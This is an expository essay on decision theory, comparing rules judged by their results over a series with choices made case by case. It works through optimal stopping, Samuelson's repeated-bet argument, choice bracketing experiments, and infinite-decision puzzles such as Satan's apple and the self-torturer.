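# Judging a rule by its results over many cases, and choosing one case at a time

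## Single choices, series and rules

Someone who repeatedly faces the same kind of choice can decide afresh each time or adopt a rule and follow it. The question of which works better arises in decision theory, the study of how to choose well when results are uncertain, and in game theory, which adds other people who are also choosing. Both fields include cases where the rule with the best overall results requires an act that looks wrong in the particular case.

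For example, a driver is looking for parking on a street where free spaces come and go, and there is a paid garage on the corner. The driver's rule is to loop round the block three times and then use the garage. After three loops without finding a space, the driver heads for the garage, but a passenger objects. The street hasn't changed, the passenger argues, so another loop is worth as much now as the first one was, and the driver should either keep looping or have gone straight to the garage. By this reasoning, a driver can justify making no loops or looping until a space turns up, but not giving up after three.

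The "loop" can also be a round of waiting, as when someone at a bus stop gives the bus another five minutes before hailing a taxi, or a round of thinking, as when a chess player goes over the position once more before moving. Mathematicians call the study of such choices optimal stopping. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines it as the problem of choosing when to take a given action, based on observations that arrive one after another, to maximize the expected payoff or minimize the expected cost. Examples include deciding when to replace a machine, hire a secretary or reorder stock. Russo (2023) mentions the parking example in a set of course notes, *Optimal Stopping*, where the driver can stop now or carry on towards the destination and risk finding nothing.

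The passenger's argument relies on a respectable principle, that only future consequences bear on a present decision. The three loops are over and the petrol is gone, whatever the driver does next. Yet the rule depends on those past loops, since it treats the fourth arrival at the garage differently from the third. Anyone who defends the rule therefore has to explain why the count matters. It may bear on the likely benefits and drawbacks of a fourth loop, or it may serve another purpose, such as guarding against a weakness in the driver. If it does neither, the passenger is right.

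### The terms

An *instance*, or case, is one occasion when somebody has to choose. The driver faces one each time the car reaches the garage entrance, so a single evening can include several. The *series* is all the instances to which the same rule would apply, both tonight and on every other evening when the driver looks for parking. People who disagree about a rule often have different series in mind. The passenger is thinking of tonight and the driver perhaps of a whole winter of evenings, so it helps to settle which series they mean before comparing results.

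A *rule* is a fixed instruction that settles what to do in every instance of a described kind. *Case-by-case choice* means picking, in each instance, the act that looks best at the time. Economists call this discretion, which *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) defines as selecting the decision that is best given the current situation and a correct evaluation of the position it leaves the chooser in. A chooser in this sense counts the later effects of each act, so a defender of rules cannot simply object that case-by-case choice is short-sighted.

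A *policy* is a complete plan that assigns an act to every situation the chooser might observe. The driver's rule is a very simple policy because it responds only to the number of loops so far. A richer policy could also respond to rain, the hour, or the reversing lights of a parked car. A policy can even reproduce everything a case-by-case chooser would do, by listing the act that chooser would pick in each situation. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be described as following a policy. They disagree about whether to pick it by the results of the policy as a whole or by the merits of each act once its situation has arrived.

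The word "rule" also covers two different things, which the philosopher John Rawls distinguished in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). Some rules summarise how similar cases have turned out. They save time, and anyone may ask whether they fit the case at hand. Other rules define a practice, as the rules of baseball define a strike. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because four would be best on this occasion has misunderstood the game. The driver's rule is a summary. Driving round the block counts as a loop whether or not anybody has a rule about loops, so a passenger can intelligibly ask for a fourth. Rawls doubted that people would really call such a maxim a rule, but economists use the word more loosely, and their usage suits the driver's case.

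### Expected value and the two standpoints

When results are uncertain, people usually compare options by *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a ticket from a parking meter costs £3, the fine for parking without one is £40, and a traffic warden comes by one time in ten. Parking without a ticket then has an expected cost of 0.1 × £40 + 0.9 × £0 = £4, so buying the ticket is better by £1.

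The £4 is the average cost per evening of not buying a ticket, though no single evening ever costs that amount. Over a hundred evenings, a driver who never buys a ticket can expect to pay about £400 in fines, while a driver who always buys one pays £300. People can therefore use the same number to guide one uncertain choice and to forecast the result of a long run of them, which may be why they move so easily between the single case and the series.

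A chooser can work out expected values from two standpoints. *In advance*, before any instance has arisen, the chooser knows only how likely the various situations are. *At the moment*, inside one instance, the chooser also knows what they have learned about it. Suppose that on one evening in five the driver sees the warden leave the street, and that the risk of a fine is then only 2 per cent. (On the other evenings it must be 12 per cent, to keep the average at ten.) When the warden has just left, parking without a ticket has an expected cost of 80p, so spending £3 on a ticket looks silly, but the rule "always buy a ticket" still requires it.

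This conflict is shallow. The policy "buy a ticket unless the warden has just left" costs 0.8 × £3 + 0.2 × £0.80 = £2.56 an evening on average, less than the £3 for always buying, so a driver planning in advance would want the exception too. "Always buy" looked wrong at the moment only because it was cruder than the best policy available. A driver may still keep the crude rule because it is easy to remember, and it is better than never buying. A conflict is deep when the best policy in advance, with every useful exception included, still requires an act that looks wrong at the moment.

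In his discussion of punishment, Rawls tied the two standpoints to institutional roles. A son asks his father why a certain man went to jail yesterday, and the father answers that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son had asked why people put other people in jail at all, the father's answer would have been about protecting everyone else. A judge answers the first question by looking at what the man did, while a legislator answers the second by looking at the future effects of having jails. Rawls could reconcile the two answers by assigning them to different offices. The driver can't divide them this way, because the same person acts as legislator when making the rule at home and as judge when the car reaches the garage.

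### Three questions that people run together

Three questions sound alike in conversation: which rule is best for the series, which act is best in this instance, and whether the chooser can stick to the rule. People often mistake an argument about one for an answer to another.

Kydland and Prescott give an example in which the best rule and the best single choice differ. Suppose it is best for society that nobody builds houses on a certain flood plain, but that if houses do stand there, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. The best rule for the government is then "no flood protection on this plain", because people who believed it would not live there, and there would be neither houses nor dams. Once the houses are up, however, the best choice is to protect them. The government probably cannot stick to the rule, and the builders know this. They build houses because they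 expect protection, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. A law against building houses on the plain would prevent this, although protecting any houses that did stand there would still be best.

The builders act on what they expect the government to do, but the free spaces on the street come and go whatever rule the driver has adopted. Kydland and Prescott distinguish games against nature from games against rational agents, and argue that discretion fails in games against rational agents. The driver is playing against nature, so the reason for refusing to build the dams cannot also justify stopping after three loops.

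Separating these questions makes it easier to sort the remarks made in the car. "You never stop at three anyway" is about whether the driver can stick to the rule. "Three loops usually gets us there on time" is about the series. The passenger starts with a single choice, claiming that a fourth loop is as good a bet as the others were, and then judges the rule on that basis. This step needs the unstated premise that a rule can be no better than the acts it requires, taken one at a time. The premise is false in the flood plain case, but it is much harder to fault for a driver who makes no mistakes and feels no temptation.

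### Bad luck and bad rules

Suppose the driver gives in to the rule, pays for the garage, and on walking out sees a car pull away from the kerb. The driver would have found that space on a fourth loop, but this shows very little about the rule, because nobody in the car could have known. Similarly, about ninety of every hundred meter tickets turn out to be unnecessary, but buying them was right every time on the figures given. A rule that looks bad in hindsight is bad only if it was a poor bet given what the chooser knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. One disappointing evening is weak evidence against a rule, but a long series of them suggests that the driver had the probabilities wrong from the start.

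The economist Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, applied the same distinction to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in the Great Depression. The Federal Reserve let the stock of money fall by nearly 3 per cent between August 1929 and October 1930, which Friedman in retrospect considered a mistake, though perhaps an excusable one. He was far harsher about its response to the bank failures at the end of 1930, when it did little to supply the banks with cash, although it had ample power to do so and Congress had created it largely for such emergencies. But he argued that an arrangement under which the errors of a few people can do so much damage is a bad one, whether or not the errors are excusable. He was judging the arrangement in advance, so showing that each official had acted sensibly on the information available at the time would not refute him.

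### Where the contrast comes from

The oldest of the three literatures comes from ethics. Utilitarians hold that conduct should promote the general happiness, and they had to decide whether to apply this test to each act or to kinds of act. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, whom Rawls quotes at length, held that one must ask what would follow if people generally did acts of the same class, rather than consider an act "as if it were single and insulated". Philosophers now distinguish act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own consequences, from rule utilitarianism, which judges rules by their consequences and acts by the rules.

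In economics the dispute has mostly been about money. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, finds it in the British debate that preceded the Bank Act of 1844. The currency school wanted a rule to fix the quantity of currency, while the banking school preferred to trust the judgment of those who ran the banks. In a 1936 paper, the Chicago economist Henry Simons presented the issue as a choice between two opposites, but Fischer prefers to see rules and discretion as the ends of a continuum. It runs from a central bank with wide powers and an instruction to promote economic well-being to one that must buy government securities every week at a fixed rate of growth. The argument for discretion long seemed decisive. A central bank that is free to choose can always do what a rule would have required, or something else when that is better, so binding it to a rule seemed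 unable to improve results.

Friedman replied with an analogy to free speech. He thought that if citizens voted separately on whether each unpopular speaker might speak, they would silence most of them, but if they had to vote once on all speakers together, they would probably vote for free speech. He offered this as a conjecture, without evidence from actual votes, and gave two reasons. First, people care more about being silenced themselves than about silencing others, and only the single vote puts their own speech at stake. Second, a general rule affects expectations and habits in ways that no separate decision does, so people who decide case by case overlook those effects. Neither reason helps the driver much, who alone bears the burden of every loop and whose rule nobody else on the street has heard of.

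Fischer judged that Friedman's case for rules still had a logical gap, and that discretion seemed at least as good as any rule until Kydland and Prescott published in 1977. They made assumptions that strongly favour discretion, giving the government an agreed aim and knowledge of the size and timing of its policies' effects. Yet in their model, a government that chooses what is best in each period ends up with too much inflation and no less unemployment than one bound to keep prices stable. The public knows the government is free to depart from the rule, so it foresees the government's choice and sets its expectations accordingly.

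Robert Aumann gave game theory its own pair of terms, and his discussion paper *Rule-rationality versus act-rationality* (2008) applied the ethical distinction to self-interested choice. In a lecture at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he presented rule rationality, the habit of following rules that do best on the whole, as a description of how people behave, and said that recommending it would be foolish, with a few exceptions.

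## When judging the rule and judging the case agree

The passenger claims that a fourth loop is as good a bet as the first, and whether that is true depends on what the driver knows about the street. Suppose a loop costs $2 in petrol and time, the garage costs $15, and parking on the street is free. If every loop has the same known chance *p* of finding a space, one more loop costs $2 and saves $15 with probability *p*. It is worth making when 15*p* is greater than 2, so *p* must be above 2/15, or about 0.133. A failed loop doesn't change *p*, so a driver who had good reason to make the first loop has the same reason to make the fourth or any later one. On these assumptions the passenger is right, and the driver doesn't need to count loops.

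Drivers rarely know the chance of finding a space, though. Suppose that half of all days are good, with a 0.5 chance of a space on each loop, and half are bad, with a 0.05 chance, and that the driver can't tell them apart by looking. The failed loops are then evidence about which kind of day it is. Under Bayes' rule, the driver multiplies the prior probability of each kind of day by the probability of that many failed loops on such a day, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

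Out of 2,000 evenings, 1,000 of each kind, the first two loops both fail on 250 of the good evenings and about 903 of the bad ones. After two failures, the probability of a good evening drops from 0.5 to 250/1,153, or 0.217, and the chance of a space on the next loop is 0.217 × 0.5 + 0.783 × 0.05 = 0.148. That is still above 0.133, so the third loop is worth making, since it saves $2.21 on average and costs $2. If it fails too, only 125 good evenings remain against 857 bad ones, and the chance on the next loop is 0.107. A fourth loop would save $1.61 on average for the same $2. Each further failure lowers the chance again, so no later loop is worth making, and the driver should stop after three.

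The table gives the average cost of an evening for drivers who set themselves different limits.

| Most loops allowed | Good day | Bad day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 1 | $9.50 | $16.25 | $12.88 |
| 2 | $6.75 | $17.44 | $12.09 |
| 3 | $5.38 | $18.57 | $11.97 |
| 4 | $4.69 | $19.64 | $12.16 |
| No limit | $4.00 | $40.00 | $22.00 |

The two plans the passenger was prepared to defend, no loops and unlimited loops, are the two worst in the table. The passenger overlooked what the driver had learned from the failed loops. Even if only future consequences matter, the past can still be used to predict them.

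On bad days the rule of three still loses money, costing $18.57 on average when driving straight to the garage would cost $15. It also goes wrong on one good day in eight, when three loops fail and the driver gives up although the next loop has an even chance. Neither is a reason to reject the rule, because the driver cannot tell good days from bad ones. The right number of loops depends on the odds. If four days in five were good, the same calculation would allow five loops, and if even a bad day offered a chance above 2/15 per loop, the driver should never stop circling.

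### The secretary problem

In the best-known stopping problem, an employer interviews 100 candidates in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot, with no chance to call anyone back. The employer can rank the candidates seen so far but knows nothing about the rest, and succeeds only by hiring the best of the 100.

Suppose the fifth candidate is better than the first four. The chance that this candidate is the best of the hundred is only 5 per cent, which is the chance that the best of the hundred is among the first five. The best policy is to reject the first 37 candidates and then take the first who is better than everyone before. It finds the best candidate about 37 per cent of the time, and the employer still has that chance after rejecting the fifth.

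The employer should compare the fifth candidate's 5 per cent chance of being the best of the hundred with the *continuation value*, meaning what the chooser can expect from carrying on. An employer who looked just one interview ahead would hire the fifth candidate at once, because the sixth has only a 1 per cent chance of being the best. An employer who makes the comparison with the continuation value afresh at each interview, without having heard of any rule, will reject a best-so-far candidate at place 37 (37 per cent against very slightly more for carrying on) and accept one at place 38. Choosing case by case therefore leads the employer to do exactly what the rule prescribes.

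The price of the policy is that 37 times in 100 the best candidate is among those the employer sends away.

### One bet or a hundred

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues over lunch. They could name a side of a coin, and he would pay $200 if it came up and collect $100 if it did not. One of them refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would take a hundred such bets. The colleague seems to have rejected an act in the single case and accepted it for the series, without being tempted or making any obvious mistake.

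The hundred bets are attractive because they bring in $5,000 on average, and the colleague loses money overall only if he wins 33 tosses or fewer. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of that at about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson nevertheless thought the colleague had misused the law of large numbers. Under this law, the average gain per bet over many independent bets will very probably be close to its expected value. The law doesn't make the total safe, because the most the colleague could lose grows from $100 on one bet to $10,000 on a hundred.

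Samuelson also objected to the rule of picking whichever option is more likely to leave one better off. A person who follows it would accept a 51 per cent chance of winning a million dollars against a 49 per cent chance of losing a million. He can also end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

The colleague had assured Samuelson that he wanted to maximise *expected utility*. A utility function assigns a number to each level of wealth, and an expected-utility maximiser picks the option with the highest expected value of that number. Samuelson proved that if such a person would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during a series of these bets, he must refuse any finite series of them. Suppose his utility function is *U*, his present wealth is *W*, and the results of two bets are X₁ and X₂. Whatever X₁ turns out to be, he would rather not add the second bet, so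 the expected utility of *W* + X₁ + X₂ is below that of *W* + X₁. The expected utility of *W* + X₁ is in turn below *U*(*W*), because he refuses a single bet now. Two bets are therefore worse than none. The same argument shows that three bets are worse than two, and so on up to a hundred.

Samuelson's wording invited an objection because he described the decision to accept the first bet as already unwise. Stefánsson quotes the philosopher Lara Buchak's objection that nobody can say what taking a first bet amounts to without knowing which bets will follow. Stefánsson avoids this problem by starting with the last bet, which the colleague would refuse however the first 99 had turned out. Knowing this, the colleague can treat the 99th bet as the last and refuse that too, and so on back to the first. The reasoning assumes that the colleague is certain he will act on his preferences at each point.

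The condition about wealth matters most. To meet it, the colleague must refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the first 99 bets could leave him with, from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer. According to *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles*, a person's decision about a gamble is the same at every level of wealth only if their utility function is linear or exponential. A person with linear utility accepts every favourable bet, which leaves the exponential kind. For example, let *U*(*w*) = −e^(−0.005*w*), with wealth measured in dollars from today's level, so that doing nothing is worth −1. One bet is then worth −½(e^(−1) + e^(0.5)) = −1.008, and the person refuses it. Each further bet multiplies the figure by 1.008, so a hundred bets are worth −2.29. This person dislikes the hundred bets more than the single bet, almost entirely because of losses of thousands of dollars that practically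 never happen.

Other utility functions break the condition. Suppose the colleague weights each dollar above his present wealth by 1 and each dollar below it by 2.5, and that this reference point stays fixed as he bets. A single bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so he refuses it. Two bets leave him $400 up with probability ¼, $100 up with probability ½ and $200 down with probability ¼. The pair is worth ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25, so he accepts it. Samuelson's proof does not apply to him, because he wants the second bet whether he wins or loses the first.

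Ross (1999) argued in *Adding Risks* that it is "quite usual" for expected-utility maximisers to accept a long series of good bets that they would refuse individually. Roughly, this happens when utility rises without limit as wealth grows and does not fall too steeply as losses mount.

The economist Karl Whelan, in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (2024), doubted that this justifies the colleague's choice. He assumed, as economists usually do, that people become more willing to take a given risk as they get richer. He then showed that the wealth a person needs before accepting *N* bets rises with *N*, using a proof for small bets and calculations for larger ones. With one common utility function, a person needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, $435 to accept two and $1,103 to accept eleven. Somebody with $420 would accept one and refuse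 two, the opposite of what the colleague did. The two findings are compatible because Whelan excluded any set of bets that could cost a person all their wealth, while Ross's results allow poor people to risk losing far more than they have.

Whelan also calculated how risk-averse the colleague would have to be if he had just over $10,000. In the utility functions Whelan used, a single number measures risk aversion. The colleague would refuse the single bet only if his number were above 48 and accept the hundred only if it were below about 8.5, so no one number can explain both choices. Even 8.5 is far above what empirical studies find, so the strange choice was refusing the single bet. Whelan thinks the most likely explanation is loss aversion, a tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, which is close to the reason the colleague gave.

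Another possibility is that the colleague expected to be able to stop part-way. Whelan cites a proof by Christian Gollier that people of the usual kind will accept a bet they would refuse on its own when it is part of such a series, because they can quit after losses. But Samuelson specified that anyone who took the hundred bets had to play them all, and the colleague was relying on the law of large numbers, so he would have had little use for a right to quit early.

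Samuelson suggested that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2. Their expected gain is $50, the same as that of the bet he refused, but the most he could lose is still $100 and the chance of losing anything is 1 in 2,300. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures doubles the most it can lose, but each owner's risk falls when more owners share the same ships. A series is safer than a single case because each instance is a smaller part of the whole.

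All of this assumes expected utility theory, which some philosophers reject. Stefánsson shows that the proof needs a further principle: if you would prefer one option to another whichever of several events you learned had happened, you should prefer it before learning anything. His example is a draw of one ticket from a hundred. Option A pays $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and option B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. Each pays nothing on any other ticket. A cautious person might choose A, because both options will probably pay nothing and A pays more when it pays. If told that the ticket is one of the first 34, the same person might choose B, which is now certain to pay. An expected-utility maximiser would make the same choice before and after learning this, because both options pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100, so those tickets don't affect the comparison. Stefánsson concludes that Samuelson's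 argument cannot prove this sort of caution irrational, since anyone who defends such caution has already rejected the principle.

### Choices made in isolation

The man with the fixed reference point refuses one bet but accepts two. If he counts the second bet when he reaches the first, taking the first is worth +25 to him, the same as the pair was worth in advance, so his two judgments agree. He would go wrong only by judging the first bet as if no second were coming. Economists call this *narrow bracketing*, treating each choice as if it alone determined the result. Choosing by the combined result is called *broad bracketing*.

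Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people can end up worse off by choosing one case at a time. They asked people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Of those asked, 73 per cent took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. This pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The options they rejected give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman presented the combined odds and amounts, everybody chose the better pair.

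This shows that many people do not bracket broadly, but not that they bracket narrowly, since they might be doing something in between. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed experiments to distinguish these possibilities. Their subjects faced five rounds of one or two choices each, and only the combined result of a round counted for payment. In one experiment the subjects divided tokens between two risky assets, in another they divided them between two anonymous people, and in a third they bought imaginary apples and oranges, which were converted into money by a known formula. The same choice appeared alone in one round and with another choice in a different round. A narrow bracketer would choose the same way both times, while a broad bracketer would let the second choice affect the first and pick the same total whenever the same totals were available.

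In one round of the shopping experiment, the subject had 30 to spend in a shop where apples and oranges both cost 3, and 24 to spend in a second shop where apples cost 3 and oranges 2. The formula rewarded a balanced basket. A narrow bracketer balances each basket, buying 5 apples and 5 oranges in the first shop and 4 apples and 6 oranges in the second, and earns $15.96. A broad bracketer buys only apples in the first shop and only oranges in the second, where they are cheaper, ends up with one more of each fruit, and earns $17.56.

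Ellis and Freeman found that between 40 and 43 per cent of subjects, depending on the experiment, chose consistently with narrow bracketing, and between 0 and 16 per cent with broad bracketing. Many fitted neither pattern. When the researchers adjusted for how much behaviour each model rules out and assigned people to the model that described them best, 74 per cent were narrow bracketers, 13 per cent broad, and 6 per cent something in between. In an earlier draft, Ellis and Freeman (2020) classed 28 of 101 subjects as broad bracketers when shopping, but only 3 of 99 when investing. Bracketing may therefore depend on the task as much as on the person. The subjects were recruited from student pools and made their choices side by side on paper, so the figures are weaker evidence of how people treat choices spread over a winter.

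People might bracket narrowly to save the effort of adding things up. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, tested this with online workers who decoded sequences of letters for money. They offered one group a choice between 15 and 30 sequences, stating the total pay for each. They told another group that 15 sequences were compulsory and that it could do 15 more for extra pay. The workloads and pay were identical, which a worker could see by adding 15 to 15 and $2 to the extra pay. Yet in one version the first group wanted $2.88 on average for the additional work and the second only $2.07. Across the comparisons, the description changed the pay people wanted by 13 to 28 per cent. Because the sums were so easy, Fallucchi and Kaufmann concluded that the workers were making a mistake.

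Showing people several choices together does not always help. Moher and Koehler (2010), in *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance*, let students invest in favourable gambles and found that they risked more when they saw three identical gambles at once. The effect disappeared when the gambles differed slightly, or when the students chose between a sure sum and a gamble instead of deciding how much to stake.

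Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove that narrow and broad bracketing lead to the same choices in every possible case exactly when preferences are additive, meaning that the value of two results together is the sum of their separate values. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (2023) gives a simple example. Suppose reward A is worth α each time and reward B is worth ½. Someone who chooses A on *k* occasions out of *n* and B on the rest gets α*k* + ½(*n* − *k*). This total is largest if they choose A every time when α is above ½, and B every time when α is below ½, which is also what they would choose by judging each occasion separately.

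The driver's costs are in dollars and add up across evenings. If the driver learns nothing from one evening about the next, the rule that is best for tonight is also best for the whole winter. The loops within an evening do depend on each other, because each failure changes what the driver should expect from the next loop and a success makes further loops unnecessary.

### When the two judgements must coincide

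For an expected-utility maximiser, the best policy in advance and the best act at the moment cannot come apart if six conditions hold:

1. A best plan exists. If waiting another round always improves the result, no plan is best, and someone who always takes the better option waits for ever.
2. The chooser makes no errors in estimating chances or comparing options. A crude rule can beat the judgement of someone who does.
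3. The chooser's preferences stay the same between planning and acting. A person who decides at breakfast to skip the evening's drink may rank things differently by evening.
4. Results depend only on the acts the chooser actually performs. On the flood plain they also depended on what the builders expected the government to do.
5. The chooser remembers how far the series has got. A driver who loses count cannot stop after the third loop.
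6. The chooser counts each act's effect on the total, including the options it leaves open. People who took the sure $240 and gambled on the loss failed to do this.

The reason is that a plan's value in advance is the average of its values in the situations it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the best plan required one act in some situation, but another act would do better at that moment. Swapping the acts would raise the plan's value in that situation and, by the fourth condition, leave it unchanged everywhere else. The fifth condition lets us swap the act in that situation alone, and the third ensures that "better" means the same thing in advance and at the moment. The average would go up, so the original plan wasn't the best. The only exceptions are situations that the plan has no chance of reaching, where a worse act doesn't lower the plan's value in advance.

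Backward induction uses the same fact to find the best plan. The chooser starts with the last choice, where nothing follows and the best act is the one with the best result. That fixes the continuation value for the choice before it, and the chooser works back in this way to the first choice. The driver has no last loop, but knows in advance that no loop after the third can lower the expected cost, and so can start from the point after three failures. There, the garage costs $15, while one more loop, followed by the garage if it fails, would cost $15.39 on average. After two failures, a third loop brings the expected cost to $14.79, which is 21 cents less than stopping. After one failure the expected cost is $13.75, and before the first loop it is $11.97, the average cost of the three-loop rule in the table.

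## When waiting once more always looks better

A driver who knew it was a good day would do best with no limit on the number of loops, and would almost certainly find a place to park. In some other choices, one more round is also always better than stopping now, but a person who always takes one more ends up with nothing, or with something terrible. That person has to stop at some round, even though there is a good argument against stopping at any particular one.

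### A wine that never stops improving

In a 1983 passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), the philosopher John Pollock asked when one should drink a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which gets better for ever. Suppose that the owner will also live for ever, and that the wine is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) if opened in year *n* and nothing if never opened. It is then worth 0.5 in year 1, 0.9 in year 9 and 0.99 in year 99. Waiting from year *n* to the next year always adds value, 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), so no year is the best one to open the bottle. But an owner who always waits another year never drinks the wine, which is worse than opening it in any year.

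Opening the bottle in year *N* falls short of the upper limit of 1 by 1/(*N* + 1). The shortfall is a hundredth in year 99 and a thousandth in year 999. Any large *N* is good enough, but the owner cannot justify choosing it over *N* + 1, which is slightly better.

The methods that worked for the driver and the employer fail here. Backward induction has no final decision to start from, because another year always improves the wine. Comparing the wine with its continuation value doesn't work either. The owner can get wine worth as close to 1 as they like by waiting long enough, so the continuation value is 1 in every year, and an owner who waits for wine worth that much will never open the bottle.

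The owner could try to decide by predicting their own behaviour, but an owner who always takes the better option can't predict it correctly. If they expect never to open the bottle, waiting is worthless and they should open it now. But the same reasoning would lead them to open it next year if they waited, which makes waiting better than opening it now.

The puzzle arises only if waiting carries no risk. Suppose the owner has a 2 per cent chance of losing the bottle each year. Planning to open it in year *n* is then worth 0.98ⁿ × *n*/(*n* + 1), which is highest in year 7, at about 0.76. After that, another year's improvement is too small to make up for the risk. Real owners age and their bottles can break, so there is usually a best year to open a bottle, even if the owner can't work it out exactly.

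If waiting really is free, the owner could follow the advice in Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), which is to pick a very large number when the value has an upper limit, as it does here. When the value has no upper limit, they think even this advice is empty and one can only rank the options. In their example, God offers Donald Trump, who is in Purgatory, two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. God repeats the offer every time Trump comes out of Hell, and he accepts every time, so he spends eternity in Hell. Stopping after *N* deals would have left him *N* good days ahead, with no upper limit on how large that gain could be. They think Trump goes wrong by judging each deal without considering which later deals he will accept.

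Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, turns the advice into a rule for cases with no best option. The rule permits any option whose value is within a tiny margin of the upper limit or, if there is no limit, above a very high threshold. With a margin of 0.01, the owner may open the wine in year 99 or any later year. The size of the margin is arbitrary, but this matters little because every sensible margin rules out waiting for ever.

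### Satan's apple

An owner who foresees that they will wait forever has a reason to open the bottle right away. Arntzenius and colleagues also devised a harder case, in which taking one more step is better no matter what the chooser expects to do later.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. If she takes only finitely many, she stays in the Garden of Eden, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her for greed. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, and the value of each piece to her equals its size. Satan makes his offers faster and faster, so he gets through all of them in two minutes. Expulsion subtracts 10 from her total. Taking only the first ten pieces is worth about 0.999, refusing everything is worth 0, and taking everything is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

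Satan asks Eve to consider the first piece on its own. If she is going to take finitely many of the others, this one won't get her expelled. If she is going to take infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra half. Either way she is better off taking it. The same holds for every later piece, so Eve takes them all and is expelled from the Garden.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject Satan's conclusion for the case where Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once. They compare her decision to choosing a party outfit from a finite wardrobe. If one pair of trousers goes better than any other with whatever else the person wears, the best outfit must include that pair, because otherwise swapping it in would improve the outfit. This reasoning works only if there is a best outfit. Eve has no best selection of pieces, so she needn't include every piece that would improve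 a selection, and may take just the first million.

If Eve decides one piece at a time, the answer depends on how much control she has over her later choices. If she can bind herself irrevocably, she can commit to taking a million pieces and no more. If she believes that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if she cannot bind herself and is sure that her present choice has no influence on the later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece. A plan she can revise doesn't help, because after a million pieces the next one is still worth taking.

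To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an endless line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 cannot affect the others' decisions and can only gain or lose one piece for her. Each adviser tells her to take the piece, and none of them has given bad advice.

They conclude that Eve is unlucky and not irrational. In their view, people face decisions one at a time, so a person who makes each decision correctly has done nothing wrong, however badly the series turns out. Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself. Her power to do so would have to be extremely reliable, because with even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of lapsing at each later piece, she would almost certainly lapse infinitely often.

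Meacham thinks this defense is inadequate, because Eve would have been fine only if she could bind herself, and she can't, so the theory still leads her to disaster. He grants that a theory is not at fault for a disaster that no other theory could avoid, but another theory can avoid this one. Under that theory, Eve should choose the act that belongs to the plan she would have bound herself to at the start. If that plan is to take a million pieces, she is permitted to stop there even though nothing binds her.

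Meacham is right that Eve has a usable alternative, but it requires her to refuse piece 1,000,001, even though taking it would leave her better off, whatever she is going to do afterwards. Adding an exception for that piece would not remove the conflict between judging her policy as a whole and judging each choice separately, because the same argument would then apply to the next piece.

Eve's problem also weakens a standard argument about preferences. Philosophers often hold that it is irrational to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a trader could keep exchanging these options with such a person and charge a fee each time. They call this a money pump. According to *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, choosers like Eve are also vulnerable to a money pump, although their preferences have no obvious defect. If Eve's problem has no solution, being vulnerable to a money pump doesn't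 prove that someone's preferences are irrational.

### The self-torturer

Nobody ever has to make infinitely many choices, but a difficulty like Eve's can arise with finitely many. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, produced one with only a thousand steps.

A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000. At the start of each week he can try out different settings, and then the dial returns to where it was. He then either leaves it there or advances it by one setting in exchange for $10,000. He can never turn it back. He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, but the high settings are agony, and once he reached them he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

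At every setting he seems to have a good reason to advance, since he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. If he always acts on it, he ends up with $10 million and a life of pain, which he likes less than having neither. He therefore prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because setting 1,000 would have to score both higher and lower than setting 0. The proof that the best policy and the best act coincide assumes an expected-utility maximiser, so it doesn't apply to him.

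Quinn thought most people are in a similar position. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013), he points out that one more bite of food gives pleasure and won't make anyone look fatter, but very many bites will. He suggests the same may be true of puffs of tobacco and lung cancer, or of idle moments and wasted lives.

His own answer was that the man should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will prefer to go one step further when he gets there. This is an early example of what philosophers now call resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan because one adopted it.

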